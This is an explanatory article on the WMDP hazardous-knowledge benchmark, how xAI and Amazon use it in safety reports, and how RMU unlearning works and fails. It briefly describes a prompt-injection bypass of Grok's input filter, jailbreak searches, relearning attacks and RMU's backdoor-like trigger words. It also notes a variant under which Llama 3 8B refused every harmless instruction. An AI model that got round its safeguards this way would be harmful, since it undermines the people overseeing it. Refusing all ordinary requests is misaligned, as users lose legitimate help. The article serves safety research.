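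The ratios from the two studies are not directly comparable, because one counts correct answers and the other counts completed laboratory tasks. But together they suggest that AI helped novices much more with answering questions than with doing the work. WMDP measures something closer to answering questions, although the threat it is meant to track depends on doing the work.

Knowledge still matters, because some of the failures came from bad information rather than poor lab technique. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix these errors, and today's are much stronger than the mid-2025 models used in the trial. In the computer-based study, the models working alone often outperformed the novices they were assisting, so people may also learn to use them better.

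The laboratory trial also can't show how much the difficulty of getting materials would hinder an attacker. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Such an attacker would presumably succeed less often, with or without AI.

The clearest benefit of AI in the trial was in cell culture, the routine work of keeping cells alive and growing. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at this, about six days sooner than the other group, where 55.3% did. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. Cell culture is ordinary biology, which unlearning is supposed to preserve. A model could therefore score at chance on WMDP after unlearning and still give a novice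 much of the practical help that made a difference in this trial.

The argument about bottlenecks applies less to cybersecurity. A cyberattack requires no laboratory, and a model with access to a computer can carry out some of the steps itself. Multiple-choice questions are also a weaker guide there, because they don't test whether a model can complete an attack. Li and colleagues accept that some hazards may appear only in tests that cover a whole task.

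## How AI developers use WMDP in their safety reports

Developers can use WMDP to report a model's hazardous knowledge or, as Li and colleagues proposed, treat a high score as a reason for closer testing. They can also run the test with a safeguard switched on to see whether the score falls.

xAI, which makes the Grok models and now also trades as SpaceXAI, has published WMDP scores for several models and once proposed limits on them. The company has ties to the benchmark's authors: Dan Hendrycks became its safety adviser in 2023, and SecureBio helped it build a test of its own.

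### Scores for the Grok models

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives separate scores for the version offered through the API and the one behind the consumer website. A year later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gave scores for Grok 4.6 and its predecessor, Grok 4.5. The table adds GPT-4's scores from 2024 for comparison, and the brackets show the share of answers known after the correction for guessing.

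| Model | Scores published | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | April 2024 | 82.2% (76%) | 64.7% (53%) | 55.3% (40%) |
| Grok 4, API | August 2025 | 87% (83%) | 83% (77%) | 79% (72%) |
| Grok 4, website | August 2025 | 88% (84%) | 85% (80%) | not reported |
| Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | 90.9% (88%) | 87.3% (83%) | 83.2% (78%) |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.0% (87%) | 85.3% (80%) | 90.1% (87%) |

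xAI switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models know and not what they are willing to tell users. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose. Li and colleagues' procedure gives a model no chance to reason before it answers, whereas xAI ran Grok 4.5 and 4.6 at a high "thinking effort" setting.

xAI gives no human score for WMDP, so nobody can tell from these figures whether Grok knows more than a biologist or a chemist. It does give human scores for two other tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has questions about practical laboratory problems, written by dozens of virologists. Experts average 22.1% on it, and the API version of Grok 4 scored 60%. In BioLP-bench, the model has to find a mistake that someone has introduced into a laboratory protocol. Experts average 38.4%, and Grok 4 scored 47%. The virology comparison is inexact because xAI left out the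 questions with images, but the gap is large.

### What followed from the scores

xAI cautions that a high score on these tests indicates greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". Even so, it cited Grok 4's strong results in biology and chemistry as the reason for adding filters that block detailed help with critical steps towards a weapon.

xAI drew on three tests for its decision on biology. WMDP was the only chemistry test it reported, so the chemistry filter is the clearest case of a WMDP score contributing to a safeguard. xAI did not say how low the score would have had to be to make the filter unnecessary.

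xAI added no such filter for cybersecurity, where Grok 4 scored 79% on WMDP. Outside testers had found that the model was still worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete attack, and xAI decided that training and instructing it to refuse was enough. xAI also reported that Grok 4 solved 43% of the hacking exercises in the CyBench test. It gave this evidence of what the model could do more weight than the multiple-choice score, but had no comparable evidence for chemistry.

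### From score limits to restricted requests

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft risk framework with example limits of 65% on WMDP biology and 50% on WMDP cybersecurity. After the correction for guessing, these correspond to knowing 53% and 33% of the answers. Both limits were below GPT-4's scores, which the draft listed for reference. The draft included no limit for chemistry.

Under the draft, safeguards would count as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits. xAI was therefore proposing to check its safeguards with WMDP, which is badly suited to the ones it had in mind. The standard procedure gives a model no chance to refuse, so refusal training may hardly change its score. If the model writes its answers instead, it can get under the limit by declining to answer, and the low score is then little evidence of what it would reveal after a jailbreak. The experts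 also chose questions that were safe to publish, so a model that refuses them is refusing harmless questions.

A limit of this kind makes more sense for unlearning, which should lower the score even when the model tries to answer. But the draft's examples of safeguards were refusal training, filters and circuit breakers (which interrupt the activations behind harmful outputs), not unlearning.

xAI's finished framework of August 2025 set no limits on WMDP scores. xAI kept the benchmark on its list of tests but required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in an internal biology and chemistry test, developed with SecureBio, before release. The internal test is a better check on a safeguard because it uses requests that the model should refuse. xAI kept both the list and the release condition when it updated the framework in December 2025.

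xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows how much such results depend on the attacker's effort. The input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and almost none in chemistry. When the testers added a prompt injection, which is text meant to override the system's instructions, it missed 20% and 12%. The model itself may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so these are not the rates at which it gave dangerous answers.

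The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 is much less specific. In it, xAI (2026) gives no benchmark or numerical threshold and says that its final decisions reflect an overall judgment of the evidence. Six weeks later, in the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI described the biology and chemistry tests, including WMDP, as "safety-threshold evaluations" under the framework. The company says that Grok 4.6 scores below the thresholds for dual-use knowledge and takes this as a sign that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained.

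Grok 4.6 scored 90% on WMDP biology and 67.4% on the virology test. These scores don't make it obvious that a trained person would gain little from the model, and outsiders can't check that claim without knowing the thresholds. The claim may be true, but a WMDP score can't establish it.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had already argued that the more specific version, from August 2025, did very little to reduce risk. It called the plans for preventing misuse a lesser problem than those for misaligned models.

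### Amazon and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Amazon uses WMDP as one of several tests. According to *Amazon Nova Premier*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, Amazon assessed the model with WMDP, BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA, a set of questions about repairing laboratory protocols. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) combined automated tests with uplift studies and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and judged the model against Amazon's thresholds for release. A WMDP score in such a process is evidence about a model's knowledge, and the release decision also depends on tests with people.

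Amazon was still reporting WMDP results in January 2026. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) compares three Nova models on the biology and chemistry questions, alongside ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and the virology test. Nova 2.0 Lite can reason at low, medium or high effort, and Amazon used whichever setting gave the best result. This is sensible for a safety test because underestimating a model's capabilities is worse than overestimating them.

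The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) included evaluations of biological and chemical risks by the lab's partner, Concordia AI. The February 2026 update covers five other areas instead: cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Most of these depend on how a model behaves over many steps, which a test of factual knowledge can't measure.

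### Why high scores stop being informative

WMDP has become less useful for comparing leading models because they already answer most of it correctly. A simple model from test theory, the Rasch model, shows why. It ignores guessing and gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the ability of the person or model taking the test and d is the difficulty of the question. Suppose that all questions are equally difficult. If a rises by one unit, a model that scored 50% will now score 73%, a gain of 23 points. The same improvement takes a model from 90% to only 96%. Some questions probably also have wrong or disputed answers, which puts the highest meaningful score somewhat below 100%.

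The remaining differences are small enough to be noise. Grok 4.6 scored 0.9 points lower than Grok 4.5 in biology, or about 11 of 1,273 questions, and 2 points lower in chemistry, or about 8 of 408. These drops are not good evidence that the newer model knows less. On practical questions from LAB-Bench, a test of everyday laboratory and research skills, Grok 4.6 scored 80.7%, up from 71.1% for Grok 4.5.

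The score on the multiple-choice cybersecurity questions rose from 83.2% for Grok 4.5 to 90.1% for Grok 4.6, but scores on practical hacking tasks rose less. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software flaws, the score rose from 79.0% to 79.7%. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, it rose from 35.2% to 39.8%.

High scores also weaken the case for using WMDP as a screen. Any cautious threshold would now flag every model in the table, so a developer of a leading model might as well skip it and start with the closer tests. The benchmark can still distinguish between weaker models, and between a model before and after unlearning.

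### Tests closer to real misuse

Knowledge scores have also become less important because companies have changed how they argue that their models are safe. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes between arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities and arguing that it is safe despite having them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used to make the first argument about biology. They now say that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and they rely on safeguards to prevent this. Once a company accepts that possibility, another high score on a knowledge test adds little, and the main question is whether the safeguards work.

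OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have turned to tests that are harder to pass by recalling facts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with or without the model's help. In July 2025 OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on virology troubleshooting and on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Google has tested its Gemini models on hacking challenges of increasing difficulty.

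The limits of multiple-choice tests are clearest in cybersecurity. In its June 2026 framework, xAI acknowledges that leading models working as agents can already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, writing exploits, and planning and carrying out an attack. No multiple-choice test measures this ability, because the model has to identify the problems itself and keep going when its attempts fail.

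Tests of safeguards have become more realistic too. LatchBio, a biology software company, gave models 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid a biological hazard, for instance in attached data or mislabelled files. It mixed these with routine tasks so that a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and was the only model to exceed 50% on both. The same model had refused 100% of SpaceXAI's internal set of dangerous biology requests, so a safeguard that stops every recognisable request may still miss many disguised ones.

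SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (September 2026) cites LatchBio's safety benchmark and an internal test of risky cybersecurity requests, but gives no WMDP score.

### No known use of RMU in commercial models

Developers have adopted the benchmark, but none appears to have said that it applied RMU or a similar unlearning method to a model it released commercially. The closest technique in xAI's documents is circuit breakers, which the February 2025 draft mentioned and which, like RMU, act on a model's activations. By August, xAI's list of safeguards no longer included them and consisted of safety training, instructions to the model, and filters.

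Companies that keep their weights private have practical reasons to prefer filters to unlearning. They can update a filter without retraining the model, and can switch it off for particular customers. xAI's 2025 frameworks allow vetted users, such as safety auditors, to get answers that are withheld from everyone else. To do this with unlearning, xAI would need a second set of weights.

Unlearning may also remove too much useful knowledge, as RMU did with Zephyr-7B's knowledge of ordinary virology, and companies now sell their models to biologists. SpaceXAI says it considers refusing legitimate biological work as serious a risk as helping an attacker. A developer with that view would need a much more precise unlearning method before it replaced its filters.

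## How RMU makes a model fail on dangerous topics

RMU is a short round of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. After training, an early layer produces nearly the same meaningless vector for every token of such text. The later layers receive almost no usable information about the text, so the model gives wrong answers or writes nonsense. On harmless text, the activations should stay close to the originals.

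### The algorithm step by step

RMU starts with two copies of the model. One has frozen weights and is used only to supply the original activations for comparison. Training changes the other copy, which becomes the unlearned model.

Before training, the program creates a random vector u with as many components as an activation vector (4,096 in Zephyr-7B). It draws each component at random between 0 and 1, then rescales the vector to length 1. This vector stays the same throughout training. The developer chooses a layer ℓ to intervene at, a number c that sets the length of the target vector, and a number α that sets how strongly training protects the model's behavior on harmless text.

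Each update then has three steps:

1. The program runs some hazardous text through the copy in training and takes each token's activation a at layer ℓ. The forget loss is the average squared distance between these activations and the target, c times u.
2. It runs some Wikipedia text through both copies. The retain loss is the average squared distance between each token's activation a in the copy in training and its activation a₀ in the frozen copy.
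3. It multiplies the retain loss by α, adds the forget loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total.

In symbols, where ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v:

forget loss = average of ‖a − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens

retain loss = average of ‖a − a₀‖² over harmless tokens

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Nothing in these formulas refers to right or wrong answers. The wrong answers are a consequence of the spoiled activations.

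Li and colleagues got good results by changing only layer ℓ and the two layers before it, which are layers 5, 6 and 7 in Zephyr-7B. Within these layers, they changed only the MLPs, which process each token separately and which they regard as the place where a model stores knowledge. Changing so few weights saves enough memory to make the method practical for a model with 34 billion weights. The later layers, about three-quarters of Zephyr-7B, keep their original weights.

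To remove two subjects, the program alternates between one update on biology and one on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates, far fewer than pretraining uses. The best settings they found differed considerably between models.

| Model | Layer ℓ | c | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

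### An example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. With Zephyr-7B's c of 6.5, the target is (3.9, 5.2). If a hazardous token has the activation (1, 0), its forget loss is

(1 − 3.9)² + (0 − 5.2)² = 8.41 + 27.04 = 35.45

If an update moves a harmless token's activation by 0.1, the squared distance is 0.01. α multiplies this by 1,200, so the drift adds 12 to the total loss. A drift of 0.17 would add about 35, as much as leaving the hazardous token's activation where it was.

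To reduce the total, training therefore has to move activations on hazardous text by about six units while barely changing those on Wikipedia text, rather than push every activation to the target. The same three layers process both kinds of text, so they must learn to respond to features that distinguish the two. In effect, the model learns to detect text that resembles the forget set and to overwrite its activations.

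### From CUT to RMU

The original method, CUT, had the more ambitious aim of making the model process dangerous topics as a beginner would. Li and colleagues took keywords from their threat models, such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing", and wrote two prompts for each, telling the model in one that it was a novice at the subject and in the other that it was an expert. They subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones to get a vector that was supposed to represent a lack of knowledge. CUT then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text by c times this vector.

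When Li and colleagues tested the parts of CUT separately, they found, contrary to their expectations, that its performance came from making the activations longer and that the novice direction contributed nothing. Replacing that direction with a random one of the same length gave similar results. In Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 updates, while those on ordinary biology and computing text stayed close to their original length.

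After RMU, a model asked about virology may write strings of repeated words, because its later layers receive noise as input. This differs from how a novice would fail, which is by giving a coherent answer with mistakes in it.

### Why long activations cause wrong answers

Making the target vector long makes it harder for later layers to pick up useful information. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the next layer rescales the sum to a standard length before using it. If the vector is long and meaningless, useful information that a layer adds hardly changes its direction. In the two-dimensional example, adding the hazardous token's original activation, (1, 0), to the target gives (4.9, 5.2), which points only about 6 degrees away from u. If c were 1, the same addition would turn the vector by 27 degrees.

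Dang, Pham and colleagues worked out what this does to a model's output in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025). They assume that training has succeeded, meaning the activation of every hazardous token at layer ℓ is c·u plus a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input for every hazardous prompt, so the next token hardly depends on the ones before it. To a first approximation, the logits vary randomly around fixed values that don't depend on the question.

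To test this, they gave Zephyr-7B the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, had it generate 30 tokens for each, and recorded the highest logit at every step. After RMU, these logits tended to be lower and more tightly clustered, which they interpret as lower confidence. The highest logit is only a rough measure of confidence, because a token's probability depends on the gaps between logits. Still, both this result and the model's gibberish output fit the theory.

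In their experiments, increasing c made activations on hazardous text line up more closely with u and lowered WMDP accuracy further, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy. Choosing c therefore means balancing forgetting against general ability.

The right value of c also depends on the layer. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked in Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. Activations get longer as text passes through the model, and in the later layers they were already longer than 6.5 before training. At those layers, the forget loss did not converge and the activations stayed the same length. This probably helps explain why Li and colleagues needed a c of 300 at layer 15 of Yi-34B.

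Dang and colleagues therefore proposed Adaptive RMU, which sets the length of the target separately for each hazardous text. It replaces c with β times the length of the original activation. They used β = 5, which makes the target five times as long as the original activation at any layer. A developer still has to find β by trial and error, but doesn't need to search for a new c for each layer.

Adaptive RMU worked at most layers. At layer 7, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 23.7% in biology and 26.5% in cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% on both for ordinary RMU in the same study. MMLU accuracy was 55.0% with Adaptive RMU and 56.8% with ordinary RMU. The lower biology and cybersecurity scores may not be better unlearning, since the ideal score is somewhat above chance and the extra drop may reflect more damage to harmless biology knowledge.

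### Results on three models

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B:

- LLMU trains the model to get worse at predicting the hazardous text and to respond to it with random answers, while preserving its performance on normal text.
- SCRUB keeps a frozen copy as a teacher. It trains the model to disagree with the teacher on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set.
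- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) looks for weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, and shrinks them.

The table also includes MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in conversation. GPT-4's own replies scored 9.13.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
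| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | None | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

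After correcting for guessing, RMU cut the share of biology questions that Zephyr-7B could answer from 52% to 8%, and the share of cybersecurity questions from 25% to 4%. The model lost only one point on MMLU. Its accuracy on chemistry, which Li and colleagues did not try to remove, stayed at 45.8%. The other three methods removed less hazardous knowledge and did more damage to general ability.

RMU's lead is large, but the comparison was not entirely even. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them to language. They also note that SCRUB is known to do badly without most of the relevant training data, which nobody has for a whole field of science. SCRUB's results also seem to depend heavily on its settings. It scored 7.09 on MT-Bench in the paper's first release and 1.43 in the revised version, though its results on the other tests were similar.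 Li and colleagues searched over settings for every method, but they tried the older methods only on Zephyr-7B because the results there were poor.

Other researchers have confirmed that RMU preserves general ability better than LLMU. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Zephyr-7B's perplexity on web text rose from 7.9 to 8.5 after RMU with the WMDP material, but to about 30,000 after LLMU. The loss of general ability was larger when the same study used RMU to remove a separate biology dataset from a Llama model, whose accuracy on MMLU's other subjects fell from 64.1% to 54.6%.

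Anyone can download the unlearned model's weights, which come with the Center for AI Safety's *Zephyr RMU* model card. The card lists the same scores as the paper. Access to the weights has made it easy for others to study the model, and *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* later analyzed its internals.

### Linear probes and one prompt attack

A low WMDP score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, so Li and colleagues ran two more tests to see whether they could still extract it.

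In one test, Li and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict the correct option from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. If a probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer even if the model itself answers incorrectly. They trained probes at every layer on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than superficially hide the information.

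The probe test does not fully support that conclusion. A probe reads activations, and RMU trains the model to replace its activations on hazardous text with noise. RMU leaves the weights in the later layers unchanged, and probes there would fail even if those weights still held the knowledge. Each probe also had thousands of input values but only several hundred questions to learn from, so it could have missed a weak signal. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning test, which restored the lost performance, suggests that the knowledge was still in the model.

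The other test was an automated jailbreak search, which adds 20 tokens of apparent nonsense to a question and keeps changing them to make the model more likely to start a helpful reply. The search had got the original Yi-34B to answer two hazardous questions in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, the model was still producing gibberish at 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful graphics processor.

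Li and colleagues describe this as a qualitative experiment, and it supports only limited conclusions. They tried one attack on one model with one question from each subject. An attack that worked on half of all hazardous questions would still fail on both questions a quarter of the time. The search also only had to overcome a refusal in the original model, whereas in the unlearned model it had to get coherent text out of corrupted activations.

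Dang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't assume that RMU removed any knowledge. At each step, the search estimates how replacing each added token would affect its chance of success. It uses a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the input changes the output. In an RMU model, the activations at layer ℓ are close to c·u whatever the tokens are, so the gradient is close to zero for every replacement and can't guide the search.

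This would be useful protection against attacks that use the gradient to search for a prompt, because it would make them slower and need more computation. But an attacker who found a working prompt in some other way, or who could change the model's activations directly, would not need the gradient. Dang and colleagues ran no new attacks to check their explanation, and relied on Li and colleagues' two prompts as confirmation.

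### Lost virology and computer security

RMU lowers the average MMLU score only slightly, but it causes large losses in the subjects closest to the hazardous material. Virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so if all subjects counted equally, a 26-point loss in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
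| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

Zephyr-7B lost practically all of its measurable knowledge of virology and, after correction for guessing, half of its knowledge of computer security. The test questions in these subjects are introductory, and Li and colleagues say that RMU removes too much. The model kept much more of its knowledge of broader subjects such as college biology, so the damage is concentrated in topics close to the forget set.

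The choice of retain set is part of the reason. Training on Wikipedia text helps protect general knowledge, but the text contains too little virology to protect the harmless parts of that field. Li and colleagues also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing texts. They found that RMU worked better with Wikipedia, because training on texts too similar to the forget set could teach the model what RMU was meant to remove. They published the unused sets, hoping that later methods could make better use of them.

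Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when the retain set comes from the same subject as the forget set. The two sets shared about 21% of their words in biology and about 28% in cybersecurity. RMU did badly at both forgetting and retaining. Zephyr-7B kept much more of its WMDP accuracy, and lost more of its general ability, than when the retain set was Wikipedia.

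| Retain set | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original model) | None | 64.7% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| Wikipedia | RMU | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia | SRMU | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| Same subject | RMU | 48.5% | 41.1% | 51.9% |
| Same subject | Adaptive RMU | 49.3% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| Same subject | SRMU | 38.3% | 37.1% | 52.5% |

Chen and colleagues propose a variant called SRMU (Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Before training, it compares how active each component of the activations is on the forget and retain sets, then sets large targets for the components that are more active on hazardous text and small ones for the rest. With a retain set from the same subject, SRMU removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU and lost about the same amount of general ability, but its 38% biology score and six-point loss on MMLU are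 still poor. With Wikipedia as the retain set, it was only slightly better than RMU. Chen and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score, so their results don't show whether SRMU preserves any knowledge of virology.

Li and colleagues also tried RMU on school and university subjects unrelated to weapons. They used openly licensed textbooks as forget sets and tested the model on a related subject it was supposed to retain.

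| Subjects to forget | Accuracy on them | Related subject to keep | Accuracy on it | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% | 58.6% → 57.1% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% | 58.6% → 55.0% |
| International and professional law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% | 58.6% → 54.5% |

Zephyr-7B kept most of its knowledge of econometrics but lost about three-quarters of its measurable knowledge of jurisprudence. Econometrics relies on statistics as well as economics, while jurisprudence shares most of its vocabulary with other areas of law. One would expect this pattern if RMU reacts to how a text looks rather than to the specific facts it contains.

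### A single word can set it off

The same sensitivity affects questions unrelated to the forget set. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, found that small, harmless changes to test questions could reveal much greater losses of general knowledge than the usual scores showed. The benchmarks were particularly vulnerable to changes that linked the material to forget with the material to keep.

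Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in RMU in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one of the wrong options with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget set. This should make most questions easier, since the new option is obviously out of place. But it lowered the RMU model's accuracy, with a reduction rate of 19.0% compared with the original model. The reduction was greater at higher values of c. For six methods that train the model to disfavour hazardous text, the average reduction rate was 43.3%.

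Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger word. RMU trains the model to produce noise in response to words typical of the forget set, and the model can do so wherever those words appear. An ordinary user might trigger the noise by mentioning a virus in a question about travel insurance.

Their remedy adds a little random noise to the original activations that the model has to match on harmless text. This makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances such as a stray word. It recovered 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 82% for Adaptive RMU, with little effect on the WMDP score or the normal MMLU score. They argue that these methods hide knowledge behind a trigger, and they don't present the remedy as a way to remove that knowledge more thoroughly.

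### Full models for vetted users

Because unlearning can also remove useful knowledge, Li and colleagues propose structured access, in which vetted users keep the original model and the public gets the unlearned one. As a precedent, they cite OpenAI, which had given some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards.

Structured access would protect much of the professional work that RMU would otherwise disrupt, but it would help other users less. A nursing student asking how viruses spread, or a small company trying to understand a security warning, is unlikely to apply for special access. They would get the unlearned model, which scores at or near chance on introductory virology and has lost half of its computer security knowledge. The arrangement also can't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who can download the original has no reason to use the unlearned one.

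Li and colleagues think the trade-off is better in biology than in cybersecurity. Most knowledge of computer security is useful to both attackers and defenders, whereas some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little use in developing treatments. They may be right about the knowledge, but RMU doesn't separate harmful from useful knowledge that finely. It reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy more in virology than in computer security.

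The results in law suggest that it was wise to leave chemistry out of the unlearning to avoid harming the model's general abilities. RMU could easily have damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry, as it did its knowledge of jurisprudence.

### Variants that change the target

The random direction has no meaning of its own, so several researchers have tried replacing it with something more useful. A model that writes gibberish is unpleasant to use, and the gibberish reveals which topics the developer tried to remove.

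*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) redirects activations so that the model says coherently that it can't answer. The method uses the layer at which the model's replies are closest to the intended explanation, a lack of knowledge, and furthest from unrelated explanations, such as a refusal on grounds of harm.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) starts from a model that has already been through RMU and applies a method called ReVa (Refusal Vector Alignment). ReVa uses 20 questions that the model lacks the information to answer, written to prompt an honest "I don't know", and averages the model's activations just before its replies. It then trains the model to move its activations towards that average on the forgotten topics. ReVa worked best at layer 18, much later than the layer 7 that RMU uses in Zephyr-7B.

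Changing the target seems to make the output more sensible but to have little effect on how much the model forgets. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found the same with a different method that redirects one concept to another. Redirecting to random noise worked only slightly less well than redirecting to a real concept or to a refusal.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond forgetting*. They looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as truthfulness, then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in one of these directions. In Zephyr-7B, using the truthfulness direction lowered average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.4% to 28.2%, while using a random direction lowered it to 25.6%. The truthfulness direction also affected other topics, raising accuracy on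 a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%. The random direction left that accuracy almost unchanged.

Some of these side effects would make a model useless. When RMU used a direction related to refusal, Llama 3 8B refused every harmless instruction in the test, compared with 3.8% before. Its MMLU score fell by only about one point, because the standard MMLU procedure doesn't let a model refuse. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have concluded that the unlearning had gone well.

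The direction can be almost anything, but it has to stay fixed during training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new random direction at every update, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell only to 53.1%, compared with 26.5% for a fixed direction. Training minimizes the squared distance to the target, and for a moving target that distance is smallest, on average, at the target's average position. Random shifts in all directions average to zero, so the model learned to leave its activations where they were.

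Length may explain most of RMU's effect on hazardous questions, but the target's direction can still affect how much general knowledge the model loses. Chen and colleagues' method gives each component of the target a random plus or minus sign. When they made all the signs positive, which doesn't change the length of the sign vector, Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy fell to 29%.

It is unclear whether any of these variants removes the knowledge from the weights. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their versions may only mask it, by changing the activations so that the model can't access knowledge it still has.

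## Removed or suppressed: what relearning tests measure

In the Center for AI Safety's 2024 launch announcement for WMDP, Li and colleagues said that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". In their paper that year, they wrote more carefully that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it works on only three layers.

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its performance on the cybersecurity questions. The knowledge may have been in the weights all along, and fine-tuning made it usable again. Or unlearning may have erased it, and the model learned it again from the forget set, which is the kind of text that would teach it.

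Whether hazardous knowledge was removed or only suppressed, unlearning fails against an attacker who has texts containing that knowledge. An attacker without such texts can recover only what is still in the weights.

### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal precisely. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Suppose the year had been 1949 and the training text said so. The original model's weights would differ between the two cases, because the model learned the date. If unlearning has removed the fact, the new weights should differ only by chance, since training involves randomness, so nobody could tell from them which date the model had learned.

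Let θ be the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and Y the right answer. The fact is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about one quantity that disappear when someone learns the other.

With two equally likely years, one bit is at stake. Suppose an attacker with access to the unlearned weights picks the right year 90% of the time over many questions of this kind. The attacker's remaining uncertainty per question is

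−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

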